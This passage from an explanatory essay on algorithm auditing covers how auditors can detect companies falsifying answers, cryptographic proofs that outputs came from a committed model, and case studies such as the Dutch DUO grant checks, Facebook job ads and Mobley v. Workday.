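The applicants don't have to be typical, because a single unexplained difference is enough to justify an investigation. But she has to rule out innocent explanations, such as an update to the lender's model, a loan officer overruling it, or a change in the applicant's credit file. To do that, she needs the date of each decision and the exact inputs the lender used, which the applicant may not have. If all 59 decisions match, the two systems probably seldom differ for people like the volunteers, but they could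 still differ for people who didn't volunteer.

Public records allow a rougher comparison. The American mortgage data leave out credit scores, so an auditor can't resubmit the applications, but she can compare approval rates by race with the rates she measured in the audit. If the audit showed a gap of 5 percentage points between racial groups and the public records showed 28, the lender would need to explain the difference, though human review or a different mix of applicants might account for part of it.

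### Labelled data that the company has not seen

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider an auditor who has a labelled dataset but no decisions from real users. The dataset contains cases for which she knows the correct answer, such as past borrowers and whether they repaid. She sends the cases to the company, compares approval rates between groups, and counts how many of the company's answers disagree with her labels. If the share of disagreements exceeds a threshold, she concludes that the answers did not come from the real model.

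Counting disagreements works when the labels differ between groups. Suppose the auditor has 500 people from each of two groups, and 60% of one group and 40% of the other repaid. Any set of answers with equal approval rates must differ from at least 100 of the 1,000 labels, or 10%. If honest models are wrong in at most 11% of cases, she can set the threshold there, which leaves a company almost no room to hide a gap. If honest models are wrong in up to 30% of cases, she has to set the threshold at 30%, and the company can easily hide a gap.

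The researchers prove that the chance of detection depends on the number of queries and on the ratio between these two quantities, here 10% and 11%. Detection is certain when the two are equal and impossible when the labels don't differ between groups. The proof assumes that every model below the threshold is equally likely, because the auditor doesn't know how the company chose its model.

The invented lender is therefore the worst case for this method, because its two groups are equally able to repay. False answers that approve both groups at the same rate could fit the repayment data better than the lender's real decisions do.

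The auditor must also keep her data secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company can always appear both fair and honest if it knows what the auditor will compare its answers with, so a public benchmark offers no protection. Private data may be hard to get, especially repayment records, which don't exist for people who never got a loan.

In experiments with US employment records and photographs of celebrities, simulated companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The researchers then gave the auditor between 100 and 5,000 labelled cases. When the model's task was to recognise smiles, the gap that a company could hide shrank to zero. In the other three settings, some of it stayed hidden however much data the auditor had. Smiles are easy to recognise, so good models have similar error rates and the auditor can set a tight threshold. Loan repayment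 is much harder to predict, so a lender could probably still hide some of the gap from its auditor.

The method can also raise false alarms, because it assumes that an honest company's model always stays below the threshold. An honest lender's model might exceed it if the lender had deliberately equalised its approval rates and accepted lower accuracy as a result. A failed test is therefore a reason to investigate the lender but does not prove that it lied.

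### Repeating queries on similar cases

Ajarra and Basu propose an audit that tolerates some false answers. The auditor submits applicants in pairs, one from each group, and learns only how the two decisions differ. With two groups, the answer is 1 if the company approves only the first applicant, −1 if it approves only the second, and 0 if it makes the same decision for both. The average answer equals the gap in approval rates, however she pairs the applicants. In random pairs, the invented lender would approve only the minority applicant 13% of the time and only the other applicant 41% of the time, giving the same 28-point gap as before.

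A bias probe is a function that predicts these comparisons. The auditor learns one by querying the pairs whose answers she can't yet predict. To guard against false answers, she replaces each query with several similar ones and uses the most common answer. The number she needs is

repetitions = [2 ÷ (1 − 2β)²] × ln(2N ÷ δ)

Here N is the number of queries the audit would need if the company were honest, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and β is the chance that a single answer misleads her. An answer can mislead her because the company altered it or because a similar pair really gets a different answer. With N = 100 and δ = 0.05, she needs 26 repetitions per query if β is 0.1 and 415 if it is 0.4. If β reaches 0.5, no number of repetitions is enough.

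In a test on the COMPAS data, the simulated company attacked answers with a probability of 0.40. The auditor's error in measuring the gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. The error of a rival method, which first reconstructs the model, rose from zero to 0.074.

The guarantee holds only if the probability that the company alters any given answer is below one half, whatever has happened earlier in the audit. An auditor can't verify this. If the company answered everything from a different system, repetition would only make her more confident in the wrong result. The method therefore removes much of the doubt about occasional false answers, but an auditor who suspects that the whole system has been swapped needs another check.

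### Committing to one model

Cryptographic methods can deal with wholesale substitution by making the company fix its model in advance. The lender would do this with a commitment:

1. It writes down its weights, 2, −1 and −2, and adds a long random number.
2. It puts them through a one-way function, which produces a string of characters that nobody can feasibly turn back into the weights.
3. It publishes the string before it accepts any applications.
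4. If a court later orders it to open the commitment, it reveals the weights and the random number, and anyone can recompute the string.

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) explain in *FairProof* that a commitment must be hiding and binding. Hiding means that the string reveals nothing about the weights, and binding means that the lender can't find other weights that match the same string. Without the random number, a competitor could guess simple weights and test each guess against the string.

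### Proving a result without revealing the model

A commitment alone shows only that the lender had chosen some model by a certain date. With a zero-knowledge proof, the lender can also prove a statement about the hidden model without revealing anything else about it. Suppose the lender wants to prove that its committed weights give the first applicant, at (0.5, 0.2, 0.6), a score of −0.4. This example uses small numbers in place of the enormous ones a real proof would use.

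1. The lender invents a random number for each weight, say 7, 4 and −3. It commits to these numbers and announces the score they would give the applicant, which is 3.5 + 0.8 − 1.8 = 2.5.
2. The auditor picks a random number, say 3.
3. The lender multiplies each weight by 3, adds the matching random number, and sends the results: 13, 1 and −9.
4. The auditor uses these as weights and gets 6.5 + 0.2 − 5.4 = 1.3. This should equal 2.5 + 3 × (−0.4), and it does.
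5. She checks that 13, 1 and −9 are consistent with both commitments. Some types of commitment make this possible because anyone can combine the published strings without opening them.

The random numbers mask the weights, so the auditor doesn't learn them. If the lender had falsely claimed a score of 0.4, the total in step 4 would have had to be 3.7, and the check would have failed. The lender could cheat only by guessing the auditor's number in advance, which is practically impossible if she picks it from a large enough range.

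This version reveals the score, and a few scores would be enough to work out the formula. Practical systems can prove the decision without revealing the score. Many also replace the auditor's random number with one calculated from the lender's earlier messages, so that anyone can check the proof later.

### Proofs of fairness and of explanations

FairProof gives each applicant a fairness certificate containing a distance, measured on every input except the protected attribute. Any application within that distance of hers gets the same decision, whatever its value for the protected attribute. An accompanying proof shows that the certificate and the decision came from the committed model, so she can be confident that the protected attribute itself did not change her result.

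The certificate doesn't rule out proxies for race. The invented lender's formula ignores race, so the lender could truthfully give the first refused applicant a certificate of 0.13, which is her distance from the approval boundary (0.4 ÷ 3). It could issue such certificates to its other applicants and still approve 36% of one group and 64% of the other.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) lets the bank prove that a LIME explanation came from the committed model and a fixed procedure. The bank and the customer each contribute a random number, and together these determine which altered copies of the application LIME uses, so the bank can't rerun the procedure until it gets an explanation it likes. The proof doesn't show that the explanation is informative, or that nobody trained the model to produce harmless-looking explanations. Ruling out such training would require a proof of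 how the bank trained the model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which covers proofs of training for language models, reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token test on models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters.

Other systems prove properties of the model as a whole. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), a company commits to its training data and weights, then proves the result of whatever calculation the auditor requests. The auditor learns the model's architecture but not the data or weights. *FairZK* (2025) calculates a fairness measure from the parameters and summary information about the inputs, so it doesn't need a particular dataset.

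Many proofs depend on a test dataset. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes proofs that a model has a property, such as fairness, on a given dataset. Such a proof is not evidence that the dataset resembles the people who apply. The invented lender could truthfully prove a gap of about 5 points on data from the less segregated city described earlier, even though the gap among its own applicants is 28 points. An independent auditor or a regulator should therefore choose the data.

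Another solution is to use the real applications. In *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), clients give the auditor commitments to their own queries, so the company can't change those queries in its records before the audit. This requires clients to take part.

### Proofs for language models

Until recently, proofs of this kind were practical mainly for small models. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that a response came from it. The same month, Solberg's *Sable* presented a system for openly available models. The table compares these systems with earlier ones.

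| System | What it proves | Model tested | Time to make a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | A fairness certificate for one applicant | Neural networks with 6 to 10 hidden units | 1.17 minutes on average, on German credit data |
| ExpProof | The origin of one LIME explanation | Neural network with two layers of 16 units | Up to 1.5 minutes |
| FairZK | A fairness measure for the whole model | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
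| FlashProve | By default, one token of a response | 400.7 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens of text, in batches |
| Sable | Every token of a response | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

Unlike FlashProve, Sable does not hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model. Sable's proof covers the whole response, including any random choice of words, while FlashProve's covers a single token by default. A single token may be enough for a matched-pair test in which a hiring model outputs "yes" or "no".

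Proving a response with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it, and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. At that price, proofs for 1,000 matched pairs of CVs would cost an auditor about $128. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what a normal system needs to process the prompt. Proving every response would be expensive for a large provider, but proving a sample for an audit looks affordable.

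However, both systems' proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. Song objects that companies normally run a different version. In Solberg's tests on one model, the whole-number version and the original had the same top choice for the next token at only 86.3% of positions. An auditor who tested the whole-number version might therefore measure a slightly different bias from that of the model customers use, unless the company also served customers with the whole-number version.

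Song's alternative checks random samples of the computation that the company ran. Its default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the computation, or just under half of the response's tokens. These settings would expose a company that had switched entirely to a cheaper model, but an auditor measuring a gap of a few percentage points would need much stricter settings, which cost more.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that saves far more time. It commits to a computation in 5.8 milliseconds, while an older system took 388 seconds to prove a 7-billion-parameter model's computation. The tradeoff is that the new method's proofs are larger and contain some of the model's weights.

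If only the auditor receives these proofs, they would show that her answers came from the committed model, but the lender might still use a different one for applicants. Applicants therefore need proofs that refer to the same published commitment, and an auditor could collect and check a sample of them. Each valid proof would establish which model produced that applicant's result, without the uncertainty about later updates. It would not show that the lender entered the applicant's income correctly or that a loan officer followed the result. In 2025, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues considered such methods intrusive and technically restrictive, and noted that they had yet to be adopted.

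### Version records and unannounced tests

Ordinary record-keeping can provide some of the same assurance at much lower cost. A regulator could require the lender to send it a dated fingerprint of the model file on the day of each change to the model. The lender would also note the model version beside each decision. An auditor with access to the file could then check its fingerprint against the deposited one to confirm that she was testing the version that refused a particular applicant.

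This removes doubt about later changes to the file, but the auditor still has to trust the lender's record of which version made each decision. Those records need protection from tampering. She can also check them by rerunning a sample of old applications on the deposited version and comparing the results with the letters applicants received.

This check requires the lender to keep old versions of the model and the inputs to its decisions long enough for an auditor to use them. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short for a yearly audit. California's four-year rule for hiring data would give the auditor much more to check, if the employer had also kept the model.

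Garcia Bourrée and colleagues write that regulatory practice currently requires auditors to notify platforms in advance, and that platforms can change their models after an audit. An auditor could instead test without notice, submitting cases through the ordinary application form, one at a time and on unpredictable days, to get the same decisions as the public. If a lender used a different model for 30 days of the year, one test on a random day would have an 8% chance of falling in that period. With 12 such tests, the chance that at least one would fall in it is 64%.

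A lender checks identities and credit files, so invented applicants may not reach its model. A regulator could recruit real people to apply instead, but it would need to protect them from the consequences, because loan applications can appear on their credit files.

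## Whether disclosure changes what organisations do

Auditors can have reliable evidence about the right system and still be unable to make its owner change anything. They need a regulator, a court, a customer or the public to act on their findings. Disclosure laws also depend on this outside pressure, because an organisation will not fix a published fault until someone makes it do so.

### From transparency to accountability

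The argument that transparency makes organisations accountable has four premises:

1. The organisation discloses the relevant information.
2. Someone able to understand the information receives it.
3. That person compares it with a standard, such as a legal limit.
4. If the organisation falls short, that person can impose a consequence or get someone else to do so.

An organisation that expects all this to happen has a reason to correct its faults beforehand. But the argument fails if any of its four premises is false. If each premise held in 70% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 24% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A law that made disclosure certain but changed nothing else would raise this to only 34%.

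The best-known critique of the argument is *Seeing without Knowing* by Ananny and Crawford (2018), which lists ten limits of transparency. An organisation can disclose so much that readers miss what matters. People can see a system's code without understanding it, and the system may change after the disclosure. Transparency can also leave individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it. If nobody has the power to respond, repeated revelations may only make people cynical. Ananny and Crawford suggest examining the people and institutions around a system as well as its inner workings.

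The best reply to these objections is that most are reasons to add something to disclosure, not reasons to keep systems secret. One competent reader can also be enough to find a fault. Few job applicants could have found the faults in New York City's published bias audits, but a small team of researchers did. Having to disclose a problem may also lead a company to fix it first to avoid embarrassment. However, a company has little to fear from readers who can't do anything about the problem, so this reply doesn't answer the objection about power.

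### Scoring companies on what they publish

Companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products, have mostly decided for themselves what to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of these companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator a company satisfied. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use. The index measures what a company publishes, not how well its models behave.

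The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. The last two figures are not directly comparable, because the indicators changed for the first time in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new topics and set a higher bar for several old ones. The set of companies scored also changed, as the table shows.

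| Companies | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in that year's index | 58 | 41 |
| The nine companies in both years | 55 | 49 |
| Of those nine, IBM and Writer | 60 | 84 |
| Of those nine, the other seven | 54 | 39 |
| The four companies new in 2025 | | 22 |

The nine companies scored in both years dropped by only about 6 points on average, so most of the 17-point drop came from the change in which companies were scored. Stricter indicators may explain some of the 6 points, but some companies did disclose less. For example, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

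The share of companies that agreed to submit a transparency report also fell, from 74% to 30%, and the researchers had to gather information on six companies themselves. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list.

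The index satisfies the second and third premises because it provides a competent reader and a standard. But a company that refuses to disclose something risks only a lower rank. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which an auditor would need to know before trusting the results. The latest edition on the index's website is from December 2025, so the scores don't show whether newer disclosure laws have made a difference.

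### The Dutch student-grant checks

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a simple rule to help choose which students to check for wrongly claiming the grant for living away from home. The rule gave higher risk scores to younger students, students in vocational education and students who lived near their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rule scored more than 350,000 students and indirectly discriminated against those with a non-European migration background, and that this discrimination went unnoticed for over ten years.

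In June 2023, a DUO spokesman said that the agency did not know students' backgrounds or select on that basis, and that it had not officially evaluated its fraud strategy since 2012 (DutchNews.nl, 2023). Discrimination occurred anyway, and DUO could not measure it without data on students' backgrounds.

Journalists from four news organisations exposed the pattern that year. The accountancy firm PwC then confirmed it, and the government apologised in 2024. Ad Valvas' *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reports that earlier evidence relied on surnames and estimates. The national statistics office shared official figures on students' migration backgrounds with Algorithm Audit, a foundation that examines algorithms, only after PwC's findings.

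The figures showed that the rule was twice as likely to label students with a non-European migration background "high risk" as students of Dutch descent. Staff then chose students with a migration background for home visits 6.2 times as often as the rest. Even among students the rule had labelled low-risk, the ratio was 1.8. An auditor who tested only the rule would therefore have missed much of the disparity. The statistics office could not tell whether staff were prejudiced, because the instructions they were given might also have caused the disparity, for example by exempting student housing from visits.

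In October 2024, a Dutch court ruled that evidence from a discriminatory checking process was invalid (Algorithm Audit, *DUO CUB*). The following month, the government set aside €61 million to repay about 10,000 students whom DUO had fined and stripped of grants (Erasmus Magazine, *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks*). In 2026 it added €80 million for students who had undergone discriminatory checks and home visits, with payments of up to €2,000 each (Cursor, *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*). Half of the €80 million is for running the scheme, which could take until 2030 (Delta, *€2,000 in compensation for discrimination by DUO*).

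The case is good evidence that outside auditors can contribute to redress when they get the right data. It is weaker evidence that access alone would have led to redress, because the journalists' investigation and the apology came before the official figures. By then the government was under pressure to respond, and students were challenging DUO's decisions in court, where the agency lost one case in four.

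Publishing the rule in 2012 might have prompted someone to ask who tends to live near their parents. But measuring the rule's effect required data on migration background, which the statistics office held and DUO did not. A law could require a statistics office to compare an agency's decisions across groups every few years and publish only the totals, so that neither the agency nor an auditor would need to see any individual's background.

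Holstege and colleagues also tested what an auditor could find without data on students' backgrounds. Their program starts with all students in one group and repeatedly splits the group whose members' results vary most. It then checks on separate data whether the group with the worst results really differs from everyone else. In DUO's case, this group contained more students who were in vocational education, lived near their parents, and were aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50.

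The result fits the official figures, but the program largely picked out the criteria already in DUO's rule. An auditor would still need to know or suspect that students with a migration background were more likely to meet those criteria. The researchers present the tool as a starting point for human experts, which seems right. The tool would probably be more useful for a complicated model whose criteria nobody can list.

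### Facebook's job advertisements

In 2021, Global Witness, a campaigning organisation, found evidence of discrimination on Facebook by buying advertisements linked to real job vacancies. It asked Facebook to show them to adults in the UK, without targeting either sex. Men made up 96% of the people who saw an advertisement for mechanics, and women made up 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses. These percentages came from Facebook's reports to advertisers, so the test used some information from the company, but not information about how the algorithm worked.

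The opposite results for the two jobs are evidence against one innocent explanation, that advertisers compete harder for women's attention and so make women more expensive to reach. If that were the cause, cheap advertisements of every kind would go mostly to men, but the nursery job advertisement went almost entirely to women. Facebook's algorithm may simply have learned which users tend to click on which jobs, but people who never see a vacancy still lose the chance to apply.

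Similar tests in the Netherlands and France led to complaints by Global Witness and women's rights groups. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's owner, Meta, had discriminated by sex when showing job advertisements. France's equality regulator, the Défenseur des droits, found indirect discrimination in October 2025 and recommended that Meta correct it. Meta said it disagreed with the French decision and was considering its options. Neither body can fine the company or order it to change its algorithm.

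In 2022, Meta settled a US Justice Department lawsuit over housing advertisements and agreed to build a system that compares the people who see an advertisement with everyone eligible to see it. It then adjusts delivery to reduce differences by sex and estimated race. An outside reviewer checked Meta's compliance, and Meta later extended the system to US job and credit advertisements. The fine was only about $115,000, the legal maximum, so the enforceable agreement probably mattered much more than the money.

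The European complainants had evidence, someone competent to assess it and a legal standard, but no body that could compel Meta to change. They could use the rulings to support a case in an ordinary court, or buy the same advertisements again to see whether Meta has changed how it delivers them in Europe.

### Evidence in *Mobley v. Workday*

A court can compel a company to disclose information and change its practices, but the US lawsuit against the software company Workday shows how much a company may still withhold from its opponents. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, according to The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case*.

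The timing suggests that software made the decision, but neither the timing nor the number of rejections shows discrimination. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday's system handled over 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every applicant had applied 100 times, and every application had the same chance of an offer, about 1,300 people would have been rejected every time by luck alone. The plaintiffs therefore need data on many applicants, including successful ones.

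The plaintiffs suing Workday have obtained some information during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. In July 2025, Judge Rita Lin ordered Workday to list the employers that had used its AI features. But in May 2026, a magistrate judge refused two more important requests, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

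The plaintiffs had asked for Workday's own bias tests, but the judge held that attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The plaintiffs pointed out that a Workday fact sheet mentioned the tests, but the judge ruled that citing their existence outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. In June 2026, Workday again said publicly that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). A company can therefore advertise its tests while keeping the results from people who say its product harmed them.

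The plaintiffs had also asked for data on people who applied for jobs with Workday's customers. The judge found that Workday did not control this data because its contracts said the customers owned it. The plaintiffs can demand the data from the customers instead, but some customers told them to ask Workday. The judge did order Workday to hand over official reports on its own workforce. Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring, so the reports could show what it knew about disparities.

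The missing data affect the age discrimination claim in particular. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective lawsuit, and more than 15,000 did. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up this group and to reject the wider class actions that the plaintiffs requested in September. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's claim that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data from discovery do not include it. The members know their own ages, but an auditor would also need the ages of the applicants they competed with.

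Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This comparison proves little because people joined the lawsuit after employers had turned them down, so they would report rejections whether or not the software made rejection more likely. A useful comparison would cover all applicants to both sets of employers.

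Judge Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. She has let claims under California law and federal disability law proceed, but nobody has ruled on whether the tools discriminate. After nearly four years, the lawsuit has produced a list of employers and an order for workforce reports, but no public measurement of the tools' effect.

The May ruling could also change how companies test. Maatman and colleagues, who work for a law firm, advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results stay privileged. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers to test regularly and to negotiate for access to their vendors' scoring data and bias tests. Companies that follow both suggestions could make hiring fairer while leaving outsiders with less evidence. The judge noted that Workday had not submitted its test data to a regulator, so a law that required companies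 to file their results with an authority would probably make privilege harder to claim.

### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, and an auditor who reports a serious fault may lose the next contract. The EU's Digital Services Act and the new Illinois law forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, but a company can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year. Auditors who take no fee can have similar worries. METR's staff, for example, admitted that they need to stay on good terms with AI companies.

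Passing an audit means less when the auditor is lenient. Suppose 20% of hiring tools discriminate. A strict auditor passes every fair tool and a tenth of the discriminatory ones, so about 2% of the tools that pass discriminate. A lenient auditor passes every fair tool and four-fifths of the discriminatory ones, so about 17% of the tools that pass discriminate. An employer that relies on the lenient audit has only reduced its risk of buying a discriminatory tool from 20% to about 17%, but it may stop looking for problems.

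There is good evidence from pollution auditing that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make audits more honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

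The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the payment alone. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than bias, because a second inspector can sample the same chimney. To allow similar checks, a regulator would have to require AI auditors to keep their data and test cases. It could then charge companies a fee, assign auditors from a list and repeat a sample of the audits.

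An auditor can depend on an organisation's cooperation and still criticise it. DUO gave Algorithm Audit data that was not public, and the results embarrassed the agency. But journalists had already exposed the problem, so a reassuring report would have been hard to believe. If a company hires an auditor before anyone has complained, the auditor has less support for publishing bad findings.

### Who chooses the criteria

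Even an independent auditor can give false reassurance if someone else chooses a narrow question. DUO could have asked an auditor whether its rule gave the same score to every student with the same education, age and distance from home. The auditor would have answered yes, and DUO could have announced that an external audit had found its rule consistent.

Ragnedda and Ruiu call a broader version of this problem "bias laundering". An organisation makes a political choice about what a system should predict and turns it into a technical target. An auditor checks how well the system meets that target, and the public sees the original choice as having the auditor's approval, even if nobody intended to deceive them. Verma and colleagues cite similar research on financial auditing, which describes an audit as "an active process of making things auditable". Organisations may therefore come to focus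 on whatever auditors can easily check.

Ragnedda and Ruiu want every important audit to answer four questions: who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains from it and who bears its errors, and who can contest its decisions. For DUO, an auditor would have had to find out why the agency treated living near one's parents as suspicious and what alternatives it had considered. She would also have taken into account the burden on honest students who had to defend themselves. Existing impact assessments could include these questions, and public bodies could require suppliers by contract to provide access to documents and allow independent testing.

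Auditors have no special authority to decide whether a fraud policy's benefits justify its harms, and two competent auditors could agree on every figure and still disagree about that. But both could establish who chose the rule, what evidence supported it and how many honest students were investigated because of it. They could report these facts and leave the judgement to a legislature or a court. They should also report who set the audit's questions and which questions those people excluded, because otherwise readers may take a pass on one narrow question as approval of the whole system.
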